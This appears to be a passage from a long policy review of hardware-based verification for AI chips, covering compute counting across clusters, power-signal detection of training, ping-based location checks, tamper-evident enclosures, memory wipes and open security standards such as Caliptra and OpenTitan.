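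Cryptographers can check much of this on paper, including who must sign what and in which order, but not whether a particular chip leaks its key. Longview wants researchers to attack the relevant parts of existing chips such as the H100, and is especially interested in flaws that a manufacturer could fix only in its next generation. An operator could also rehearse a key theft by declaring a signing key stolen and trying to replace it across a working cluster without stopping the machines for long.

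### Counting work across thousands of chips

A rule about large training runs depends on the total work behind a model, which is spread across thousands of chips. An operator could describe one large run as several unrelated smaller ones, so adding up the chips' counters isn't enough. Any method of totaling the work must also avoid counting the same work twice.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first might add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting its own work twice. They propose that a protected component beside each chip keep a table with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have affected its data. The table travels with the data, and the receiving component keeps the higher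 figure for each entry. For a million chips, the table would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

Data from outside the cluster is harder to deal with because it might contain the results of work that nobody counted. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for large inputs or delaying their use. If chips stopped at 10^26 operations and any saved result had to wait three months before another run could use it, an operator would need about 30 months to reach 10^27.

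Some rules would need a fuller record of what each chip did. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of records per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte every second, and a million chips would generate data faster than a solid-state drive can write it. The chips would have to summarize their records as they went, and the best way to do so depends on the rule.

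The arithmetic works in theory, but it is uncertain whether the protected component would see all the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues explain that processors, network cards and switches each see only their own part of a cluster, and that data centers use different layouts and suppliers. Chips also fail during long runs. To settle the question, someone would have to test the count on a large cluster with a known total while the operators tried to make it come out low.

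### Recognizing training without seeing private data

Researchers have made the most recent progress on telling training apart from other work. A chip's own software can report its activity, but the operator controls that software and could forge the reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload, then trained a classifier that separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

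The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested a classifier on each disguise without having trained it on that one, and it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time, until they added a rule that raised the figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut the speed of real training by 28 to 69 percent.

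Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach on another H200. The monitor learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A monitor for a real site would need a much lower rate.

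Kimpson also found that the monitor could fail without any sign of trouble. If the operator contaminated the recording of permitted work, the monitor could miss hidden training and still raise no alarms during honest work, as a properly functioning monitor would. Testing it with known training exposed some of these failures but not all.

Sensors on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter for a whole site. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. When the operator made no effort to hide the runs, the method detected at least 96 percent of them, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Only one of eight hiding strategies evaded it, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs using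 that strategy. In small-scale tests, hiding this way required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. However, the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a regular rhythm could also set off the detector. The method still needs to be tested on a recording from a real site with many chips, a normal mix of customers and an operator who is trying to cheat.

These methods protect privacy in one sense, because the inspector never sees the operator's code or data. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. An inspector's sensor could therefore be used to spy on the operator and its users. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well with only one in 256 measurements, so a slower sensor that reveals less might be enough, but someone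 would have to measure how much private information the slower signal still carries.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid that problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a given model produced an output, that each step of training ran as declared, or that the training had a particular property. Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to cut the time from minutes to milliseconds, but it covers only inference. Proofs also certify only the work an operator declares, so an inspector would still need another way to find out whether other chips were doing undeclared work.

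### Finding a backdoor in the verifier

The component that checks the chip could itself contain a hidden flaw. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change during design or manufacturing could spread to an entire production run. The chip's owner would worry about this too. Beijing's accusations against the H20 showed how hard it is for a manufacturer to prove that a chip has no secret functions.

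Petrie and Aarne recommend publishing the verifier's design and comparing it with physical scans of chips picked at random. Another option is to build the verifier from reconfigurable chips, whose uniform structure may make alterations easier to spot. Each device could also have several verifiers from different manufacturers, so that their answers can be compared.

Outsiders can learn from a published design what the factory was supposed to make, but they must examine the finished chips to learn what it did make. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hidden circuits become harder to find as features shrink and layers are added. A blind trial would test how well inspectors can find them. One team would secretly alter some chips in a batch, and a second team, perhaps from a rival country, would try to identify the altered ones. If the second team missed many, open designs would offer much less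 reassurance than their supporters hope.

### Speed and repairs

Engineers can estimate some of the performance loss in advance. Petrie and Aarne calculated that an H100 would use about 3 percent of its computing power to encrypt everything sent over its fastest links to other chips, and about 11 percent to encrypt everything that passes to and from its memory. Both figures are above their 1 to 2 percent threshold for burdensome overhead, so a practical system would probably need dedicated encryption circuits or would have to protect less of the traffic.

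Repairs are harder to predict. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Technicians need to reach broken parts, but a sealed enclosure is meant to keep people out. Putting more chips in one enclosure makes deployment easier but raises the chance that one will fail inside. Designers could include spare chips, though Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in some network layouts than in others.

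An enclosure that disables its chip must also almost never do so by mistake. If each one gave a false alarm once in 100 years, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about three a day. It would take a long trial of many enclosures in working data centers, with ordinary heat, vibration and maintenance, to confirm a failure rate that low, because nobody can do it from drawings.

### Which questions need hardware

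Researchers can answer some of these questions without building a new feature. They can check counting methods and signing rules on paper, and Petrie and Aarne propose starting work on automated checks with mathematical models and ordinary software. Security laboratories can buy AI chips and attack the key storage already in them. A research-only policy could pay for all of this.

The other questions concern objects that do not exist yet. Nobody can measure the cost of opening an enclosure, or its false alarm rate, until somebody has built one. Inspectors need manufactured verifiers before they can practice finding backdoors in them, and a count across thousands of chips has to run on thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore want teams to test enclosures in realistic data center conditions and have outsiders attack them.

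The line between research and prototyping is unclear even in the power studies, because a monitor that works on a real GPU is already a simple prototype. Someone could have predicted without an experiment that a bad recording would mislead Kimpson's monitor, but it took one to find out how little contamination was needed and which checks would miss it.

Waiting for complete answers could also mean waiting forever. Tests can reveal weaknesses in a design but can't prove that no state could break it, and a state that had found a way would have strong reason to keep it secret. Longview offers the more achievable goal of making tampering less attractive than the alternatives. Researchers can test a design against that goal for one adversary at a time. An enclosure that reliably shows signs of tampering might be good enough for a domestic law years before anyone would trust it in a treaty.

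Delay has a drawback too, since manufacturers keep selling chips without the features. But this does not answer the research-only argument against the later stages. The risk of locking in an insecure design is a reason to build and attack a prototype, which can be thrown away if it fails, before anybody writes a standard around the design or sends it to a factory.

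## The case for working prototypes

A prototype is the cheapest way to settle whether a governance feature works. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls on-chip mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, while sponsors of the Chip Security Act say the technology exists. Neither side can prove its claim with a design alone. A skeptic can time a working device, overheat it or try to break into it, and both sides can look at the results.

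Foundations can afford to fund prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a device for recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Philanthropists gave about $4 million to flexHEG projects in November 2024, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an analysis in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures.

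Supporters also doubt that software alone is enough. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that without security in the hardware, monitoring can be undermined in many cheap ways. That is a reason to build hardware, though only a test can show that a particular device is secure.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

The simplest feature to prototype is a location check, because current chips already have most of what it needs. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* identifies timing as the most promising method. One check goes like this:

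1. A server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signed reply.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark multiplies the elapsed time by the fastest speed the messages could have traveled, then halves the result because they went both ways.

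Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the landmark.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, through fiber | Farthest at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
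| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Limits based on the speed of light in a vacuum are safer against a determined smuggler, because radio signals travel through air at almost that speed and a chain of microwave relays could beat a cable. The difference often doesn't matter. A chip in Guangzhou would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fiber and at least 17 by any means, so a reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Guangzhou under either limit.

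Even when a chip's reported location is true, its replies take longer than these limits because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. If the cable from a landmark to a data center 250 kilometers away is twice as long as the straight line, a reply takes at least 5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 500 kilometers of the landmark.

An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying or rerouting its reply, but can't make it look nearer. The chip can't prepare its reply early because it must receive the random number before signing it. A relay computer beside the landmark wouldn't help, because it would have to forward the number to the distant chip and wait for the signature.

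*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) nevertheless warns that a smuggler could use private fiber or other fast links to shorten the delay and make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This can fool a landmark that judges distance from typical internet speeds. Suppose replies from 1,000 kilometers away usually take 25 milliseconds, but a smuggler's direct private cable cuts that to 10 milliseconds. The landmark would then place the chip only 400 kilometers away. A landmark that used the physical limit for fiber would correctly conclude that the chip was within 1,000 kilometers.

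A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is in a permitted location, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it has been smuggled. The post *AI Compute Governance* works through some examples of the method and identifies frequent false alarms as a likely problem. More landmarks near the countries where smuggling is most likely would help, and Avellar and Grunewald also want a registry that records each chip's declared site. They would use the timing check first, then a video inspection or a visit when something looks wrong. They estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

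The check works only when a chip is running and connected. If a smuggler diverts a crate on its way to the customer, the diversion goes undetected until somebody notices that the chips never reported in.

Signatures do defeat some cruder tricks. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegations, the scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real servers had left. An inspector would have caught the dummies by asking each machine to sign a random number.

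### What a stolen key would break

The timing check shows only that something holding the chip's key is nearby, so an ordinary computer with a copied key could sit next to the landmark and pass every check. An attacker who takes over a landmark can also falsify its measurements without any chip's key.

Avellar and Grunewald propose another measure that would make a stolen key less useful. Officials would pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A decoy can answer pings but can't stand in for the chip at the embassy, so the smuggler would have to get the real chip back across a border in time or explain why it was missing.

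Nvidia supplies a key as part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that encrypt a customer's work and let the chip prove its identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose replacing this key with something harder to copy. They say ion beams and laser microscopes might be able to extract the key.

Their alternative relies on small manufacturing differences between GPUs. Many threads on the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. Before a chip is sold, someone would run this race with many starting numbers, called seeds, and store the results as fingerprints. A landmark would later send the chip one of the seeds and compare the chip's answer with the stored fingerprint. It would use each seed only once so the owner could not replay an old answer.

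Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud provider. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. They have not yet tested whether fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages, heats up or is moved, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to forge one. A real system would also need to tell apart many thousands of chips.

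The fingerprint is also slow. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to allow for when it calculates the distance. An owner who sped the chip up by 1 percent would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the chip about 2,900 kilometers farther away over fiber. For now, the fingerprint is better at showing which chip answered than where that chip is.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to identify a GPU from the timing of its memory and check its position in the network, without special hardware or keys from the manufacturer.

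### The location prototype on Nvidia's H100

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the timing check has worked on Nvidia's H100. They do not name its builder or give its accuracy. Their report is good evidence that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but a regulator can learn little from it about how precisely the answer would locate a real chip.

Any H100 version also depends on the host, the server's ordinary processor. The GPU has no internet connection of its own, so software on the host must receive the challenge, pass it to the GPU and send back the answer. A protected area of the host also manages Confidential Computing. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described Confidential Computing as an early-access product that worked within one server but not across several, and they noted that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in such protected areas.

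A dishonest host can't forge the GPU's signature, so it can't make the chip seem closer than it is. It can delay or withhold the answer. Even an honest host adds some delay, and so does the GPU while it signs. If these delays totaled 20 milliseconds, the landmark's estimate would grow by 2,000 kilometers. The landmark could subtract a standard processing time, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the estimate shows, as with the fingerprints.

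Nvidia's own monitoring tool works on the same principle. An Nvidia official said it would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

### The parts of flexHEG

FlexHEG is a much more ambitious device, meant to check many kinds of claims, including what a chip has computed. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim version, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, in August 2024. In a talk, Dalrymple broke feasibility into six smaller problems and said that researchers had not yet solved all of them.

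The guarantee processor is a small computer placed between the AI chip and everything outside it. In the most robust design that Petrie and Aarne describe, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, so nobody has to trust the chip to report its work accurately. The guarantee processor checks a claim on the spot and signs a certificate. For example, it might certify that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations, without revealing the exact number, the code or the data.

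The guarantee processor can be small. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks in a Blackwell, a recent Nvidia chip, so it would need about 1/192 of the Blackwell's computing power. A simple processor is also easier to audit than a whole AI chip, and its designers can publish the design without exposing Nvidia's trade secrets.

**The secure enclosure** surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Builders could put one around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several chips or an entire rack. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside, and the owner can no longer produce credible certificates. A stricter version would also blow thousands of microscopic fuses, ruining the chip.

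Petrie and colleagues would keep the destructive tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That addresses part of Nvidia's complaint about kill switches.

The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, and authorized parties can change them. In the simplest arrangement, the owner alone decides what the chip will verify. At the other extreme, several governments would have to approve each change. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip if the firmware had not been updated for a set period, such as three months, to keep every device patched.

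This still gives somebody remote control, since whoever approves the updates could stop every chip by withholding approval. Petrie and colleagues discuss rules that would permanently allow some workloads, which would limit the damage.

Designers also have to decide whether to build all this into the AI chip or add it afterward. A guarantee processor on the chip is hard to bypass because an attacker would have to alter signals that never leave the silicon. The factory would make it with the rest of the chip, so nobody could divert chips before it was added. But any change to the main chip depends heavily on that chip's designer.

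Petrie and Aarne see more scope for outsiders in the parts around the chip:

- The network card handles data traveling between servers, up to 100 gigabytes per second on recent models. It sits on the main data path and already has processors that designers can program. Amazon fits its own network cards to Nvidia's systems, so a third party can evidently replace this part.
- The server management module plugs in and comes out easily, and it can already read the board's power use. It is not on the main data path, so an attacker may find it easier to feed it false readings.
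- A card in a spare expansion slot might read the AI chip's memory directly. A skilled attacker could fake what it reads, however, and Confidential Computing currently blocks such access by outside devices.

An outsider who wants to build a prototype without Nvidia's help would therefore probably start with the network card or the management module.

### What builders have demonstrated

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued for building prototypes and forecast compelling ones by the end of 2025. An early version worked in a demonstration that November. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that uses detailed measurements of a chip's power use, the same kind of signal that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson later used to recognize training. A team in the PL Network directory reports showing prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing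 hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere.

No complete device followed, and by early 2026 there were no active flexHEG projects, according to the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures. It blames weak incentives to adopt the hardware and the large sums needed for something that may earn little revenue. Two startups are still working on physical protection. TamperSec makes enclosures that fit existing servers and, according to a hiring post by jonathan h, stop even nanometer-scale modifications of AI chips. Earendil promises "instant, irreversible hardware destruction upon tampering attempts". Forecasting AI Futures found little public information about how secure either company's product is.

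One public test shows how a destructive response can fail. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the write-up of a security conference talk, describes eight arrangements of small explosive charges, handled by licensed specialists, on the Nvidia P100, an older data center chip. Four arrangements destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, one left it intact, and two had little or no clear effect. The speaker concluded that a well-placed charge works reliably, but a single trial of each arrangement shows only that it can work.

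These trials also left out the harder half of the problem, because the team fired the charges deliberately. A real enclosure would have to detect an intruder and react before the intruder disabled it, without ever reacting to a technician or hot weather. The speaker lists permits, safe transport and containment as work still to do.

The fullest measurements come from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that works on wiping memory. An operator who has agreed to run only certain work might keep an undeclared model in the machine's memory. Under Amodo's method, the machine must fill its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value. The inspector then requests the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that has kept something else in its memory will be missing some of the numbers and cannot recalculate them fast enough.

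Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports that the processor in its test server can do 40.9 million per second of the calculations a cheater would need to recover a missing number. If the inspector allows 1 millisecond, the cheater has time for about 40,900. Amodo therefore arranges the numbers so that recovering one takes at least 65,536.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo's program wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory. The firm then ran it on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to one tray of the newer GB200 system. It estimates that wiping the tray's memory would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the inspector included the disks.

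A paper study could easily have missed why the disks were slow. Amodo's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, which would fill it in about four minutes. Its speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, and filling it took about 95 minutes. Wipe time matters a great deal to anyone writing a rule, because a weekly 24-hour wipe would take a tray out of use for 14 percent of the time, while a 43-minute wipe would take it out for 0.4 percent. Amodo now plans to write to several disks at once and to look at data centers that keep storage separate from the chips.

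Amodo also had to correct its published results because its first wipe times did not account for part of a security requirement. It caught the mistake when only a blog post depended on those times.

Amodo's larger project is a pilot on a rack of H200s. Its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot as a recomputation system, in which network taps record what goes in and out so that another machine can repeat some of the work and compare the answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposes a similar system on a larger scale. Taps would collect the evidence, and inspectors would check random samples of it on machines cut off from any network.

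MIRI's design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, so it avoids flexHEG's most difficult requirement, an enclosure that a state cannot open. It does require more equipment around the cluster, and someone has to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps. Builders can try it on hardware that data centers already own, which helps explain why recent pilots resemble it more than they resemble a sealed chip.

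Some companies use only software and the security features already in chips. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are developing signed records of how a developer trained a model. Petrie and Aarne think such records could be ready soon and might be good enough for domestic regulation. But the software can only report on work done while it is running, and cannot stop an operator from running something else.

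### Testing against a hostile owner

Critics can fairly say that most of these results come from friendly tests, which mainly show that a feature works when everyone cooperates. The people who built each device also chose the test, and nobody at the site was trying to cheat. Tee and Happel rented chips from a cloud company that had no reason to forge a fingerprint. A smuggler or a government that breaks a treaty would own the hardware and have months to study it.

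The best reply is to hand the device to independent people and pay them to break it. Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification tools, is setting up such a test and describes it in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. A government-funded research institute will host the equipment in a working cluster and run the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. Before testing starts, the two will agree on rules for publishing both failures and successes.

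The first version adds equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. It uses two of the retrofit points Petrie and Aarne describe, a server management module and a programmable network card. The management module starts before the host does, checks the firmware of the other parts and signs the power readings. A separate computer in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed description of the work the operator claims to be doing. The system then issues a receipt and never stores the full network traffic.

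The institute's team will try to swap firmware chips, fake attestations, falsify power readings, smuggle data out through hidden network routes and physically tamper with the machines. Among other things, the system must detect when someone moves the GPUs without permission, and estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. That margin is loose for a large site, because if the errors all ran in the operator's favor, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000 of them.

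Independent testing has barely begun. Lucid's 18-month project was just starting in 2026 and has not produced results. A review by Amodo, cited by Lucid, rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. According to the review, nobody has started attacking recomputation systems, and work on securing the taps and on physical audits is behind schedule.

Even a good result would have limits, which Lucid acknowledges. Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster contains, and nobody knows how to install and check this equipment across 100,000. The system cannot see chips that the owner hasn't declared, and the institute's team cannot try everything a hostile state might, since a state would have more money and time. A failed attack would still show that the device had survived competent people who wanted to beat it, which no published test of an enclosure or a location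 check on an AI chip has yet done. A successful attack would show the builders which flaws to fix before anyone wrote them into a standard.

### Whether a prototype persuades chipmakers

A prototype also does not put a feature into products. Chipmakers control the firmware signing keys and the designs of their main chips, and they can ignore a device made by a foundation's grantee. Forecasting AI Futures points out that if customers badly wanted tamper-proof AI hardware, manufacturers would probably have invested more in it already. It puts the chance that such hardware will be on sale before 2030 at about 50 percent, but about 15 percent if governments do nothing to encourage it.

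Nvidia announced its own location check after someone had made one work on the H100. But Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act by then, so the timing does not show that the prototype persuaded Nvidia.

Outside builders can still make progress without the chipmakers, because other companies control some of the useful parts. Cloud companies choose their own network cards, and data center operators can install taps and power sensors. Demand from these buyers may matter more than a demonstration. Amodo reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Those developers buy or rent enormous numbers of chips, and a device that had withstood independent attacks would give them something specific to ask Nvidia for. They have not yet made that request, and features inside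 the main chip would still need Nvidia's engineers.

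## The case for shared standards and open reference designs

A rule about AI chips would have to cover chips from several competing companies. Supporters of the standard stage want those companies to agree early on shared details, such as what a chip reports, who issues its keys and how an inspector tests it. This takes years of negotiation, but engineers can do it without a mandate, and starting now would get it done before a law arrives.

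They would also publish a reference design, mainly for governments that distrust each other. Petrie and colleagues argue that an inspector trusted by all the major powers could solve much of the problem of verifying AI agreements, but would be extremely hard to find or create. They propose using a device instead. Rival states could trust it only if they could read the whole design and were satisfied with how the factory made and shipped each unit.

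### What companies and governments would have to agree on

Without a standard, two landmark operators could time the same chip and reach different conclusions. Suppose the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, and the nearest forbidden territory is 1,200 kilometers away. An operator who assumes that messages travel through fiber puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers and clears it. An operator who allows for radio relays puts it within 1,500 kilometers and can't clear it. The operators would also have to agree on how much time to allow for the chip to sign its reply, who may run a landmark, how a landmark proves its own position, and how many missed replies justify an inspection.

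Existing security standards cover some of the other subjects.

| Subject | What needs agreement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation format | How a chip reports its identity and firmware | SPDM and DICE | Where the chip is and what it has computed |
| Key provisioning | Who puts keys into a chip and who can replace them | Makers' own methods, with a shared one on the way | A role for a regulator |
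| Landmark servers | Messages, timing rules, positions and operators | General methods for signing replies | The rules specific to location |
| Tamper tests | Which attacks a device must survive, and at what cost to the attacker | FIPS 140-3 | Tests suited to large, hot AI chips |
| Certification | Who does the testing and who accepts the result | Government-approved laboratories and industry audits | Acceptance by rival states |

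### Where SPDM, DICE and FIPS 140-3 stop

DICE gives a chip an identity tied to its firmware. The factory puts a secret in the chip. At startup, the chip combines this secret with a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware to make a new secret, then repeats the process for each later piece. If someone changes any piece, every secret from that point on changes too. Another device uses the SPDM protocol to request the chip's certificates and signed fingerprints.

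Both standards cover a chip's identity and the firmware it started with. A genuine H100 with genuine firmware would pass the same checks in Singapore and in Guangzhou, so a location check also needs the timing rules.

Data center operators want to add their own certificates to chips, alongside the manufacturer's. SPDM also had no common way to do this, so each vendor invented its own, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops open chip designs. Engineers from Google and AMD planned to present a shared method in October 2026, and they expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5. A regulator that wanted its own certificate in every chip would need something similar.

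DICE identities usually stay fixed after the factory sets them. Microsoft engineers have proposed a way to refresh them without exposing the underlying secret, which would help with replacing stolen keys.

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for hardware and software that performs encryption. Nvidia's H100 has passed it at Level 2 of four, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, which helped Nvidia through the process. Level 2 requires that tampering leave physical evidence. Level 3 adds stronger resistance to tampering and to key extraction, and Microsoft designed a security chip for its Azure servers to meet it. But the H100's certificate concerns its encryption, so a regulator could not infer from it that the chip counts training operations accurately. The US and Canadian governments also run the testing program, and China has no part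 in it.

### Seven years for OpenTitan

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best evidence on how long an open security design takes to reach products. OpenTitan is a small, separate chip that checks a computer's firmware before the computer starts. Google began the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England. The project launched publicly in November 2019 with Google's *OpenTitan* (2019).

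OpenTitan's first tape-out took until June 2023, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024). That February 2024 announcement also called the chip commercially available, but the chips were engineering samples, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making the production version in February 2025, and Google expected it to be in Chromebooks by the end of that year. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that those Chromebooks were shipping and that Google planned to install the chip in its data centers later in the year.

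The project therefore took more than seven years to produce a product, almost three of them after the first tape-out. lowRISC credits investment by nine coalition members, including Google, Nuvoton, the disk makers Seagate and Western Digital, and the university ETH Zurich. Google invested because it had been buying security chips whose makers showed customers little or nothing of the design, and it decided that it could not fully assess products that relied on them.

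### A faster start for Caliptra

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a company builds into its own processor, GPU or storage controller. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reports that Microsoft and Google had wanted different roots of trust in the chips they bought, and that AMD tried to get its customers to agree on one. The three companies announced the project in 2022, and Nvidia soon joined. In December 2022, CHIPS Alliance took over the circuit code and firmware (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

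CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a slide presentation, dates version 1.0 of the Caliptra specification to February 2024. Shah (2024) reported the release that April in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* and expected chips containing Caliptra to reach the market in 2026. Google and Microsoft had aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024. The specification took less than two years to complete, but the chips were expected about two years later than first planned.

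Storage companies adopted Caliptra early. In October 2024, ScaleFlux announced the first solid-state drive controller with Caliptra, according to StorageNewsletter (2024), and TechPowerUp reported that ScaleFlux's customers would be able to start production in 2025. *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026) describes adoption as widespread in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage. Mains ran CHIPS Alliance at the time, and his article doesn't name an AI chip on sale that contains Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists commitments from Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips and from AMD for its server chips.

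Caliptra's founders contributed mainly through their own engineers, who helped design and check it. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post from Microsoft, reports that outside firms used mathematical methods to verify each release. CHIPS Alliance has set up a fund for joint investment in Caliptra.

No law made these companies cooperate. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in every computing, networking and storage chip they bought for their data centers. Two buyers that large can have some of the effect of a mandate. But they wanted Caliptra to protect their own servers, and they would have much less reason to pay for a feature that lets a government check up on them. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for better protection of AI models to fund some of the shared parts, such as encryption between chips. Location rules and tests against a hostile owner would still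 have no obvious commercial sponsor.

Caliptra's designers also deliberately kept it small. An engineer told SemiAnalysis that the original version would take up well under one square millimeter, and an H100 covers more than 800. Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft engineer, warned that good security technologies often get worse as managers add other functions to them. A license check for a regulator would be that kind of addition. Version 2.0 provides a second small processor for each chipmaker's own firmware, so a governance feature could run there without changing the core.

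### What a reader can learn from a published design

Anyone can read Caliptra's code, but Caliptra is a small block in a chip whose other circuits are secret. If the H20 had contained Caliptra, Chinese engineers could have checked how it starts up, but could not have ruled out a backdoor elsewhere on the chip. Nvidia's open-source monitoring agent has the same limit, because it reports on hardware that outsiders can't inspect. FlexHEG is meant to avoid this problem, because a government would need to trust only its guarantee processor, which is open.

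Even for the open part, the published code is several steps away from the finished chip. OpenTitan's partners publish a description of the circuit's logic, along with tests and firmware. Software then turns that logic into a physical layout for one factory's process. To compare a chip with its design, an inspector also needs that layout and has to check that it matches the logic. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* leaves this problem aside, placing factory inspection and the tracking of parts in transit outside its scope.

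Firmware is easier to check. If the build process always gives the same result, anyone can compile the published code, take its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the chip's attestation. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense want to list the fingerprint of each firmware package in a public log that nobody can edit, according to CHIPS Alliance. If a country's chips accept only firmware in that log, a manufacturer could not secretly give that country a special version. But the chip's root of trust supplies the fingerprint in the attestation, so these checks depend on its circuits measuring the firmware correctly.

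### Sampling the manufactured chips

The usual proposal for checking circuits is to scan a random sample and compare it with the layout. A detailed scan usually destroys the chip, so the buyer has to choose the sample after delivery, when the factory can no longer decide which units to send. If the factory changed the whole batch, one competent scan would be enough. If it changed one chip in 1,000, the buyer would have to scan about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one.

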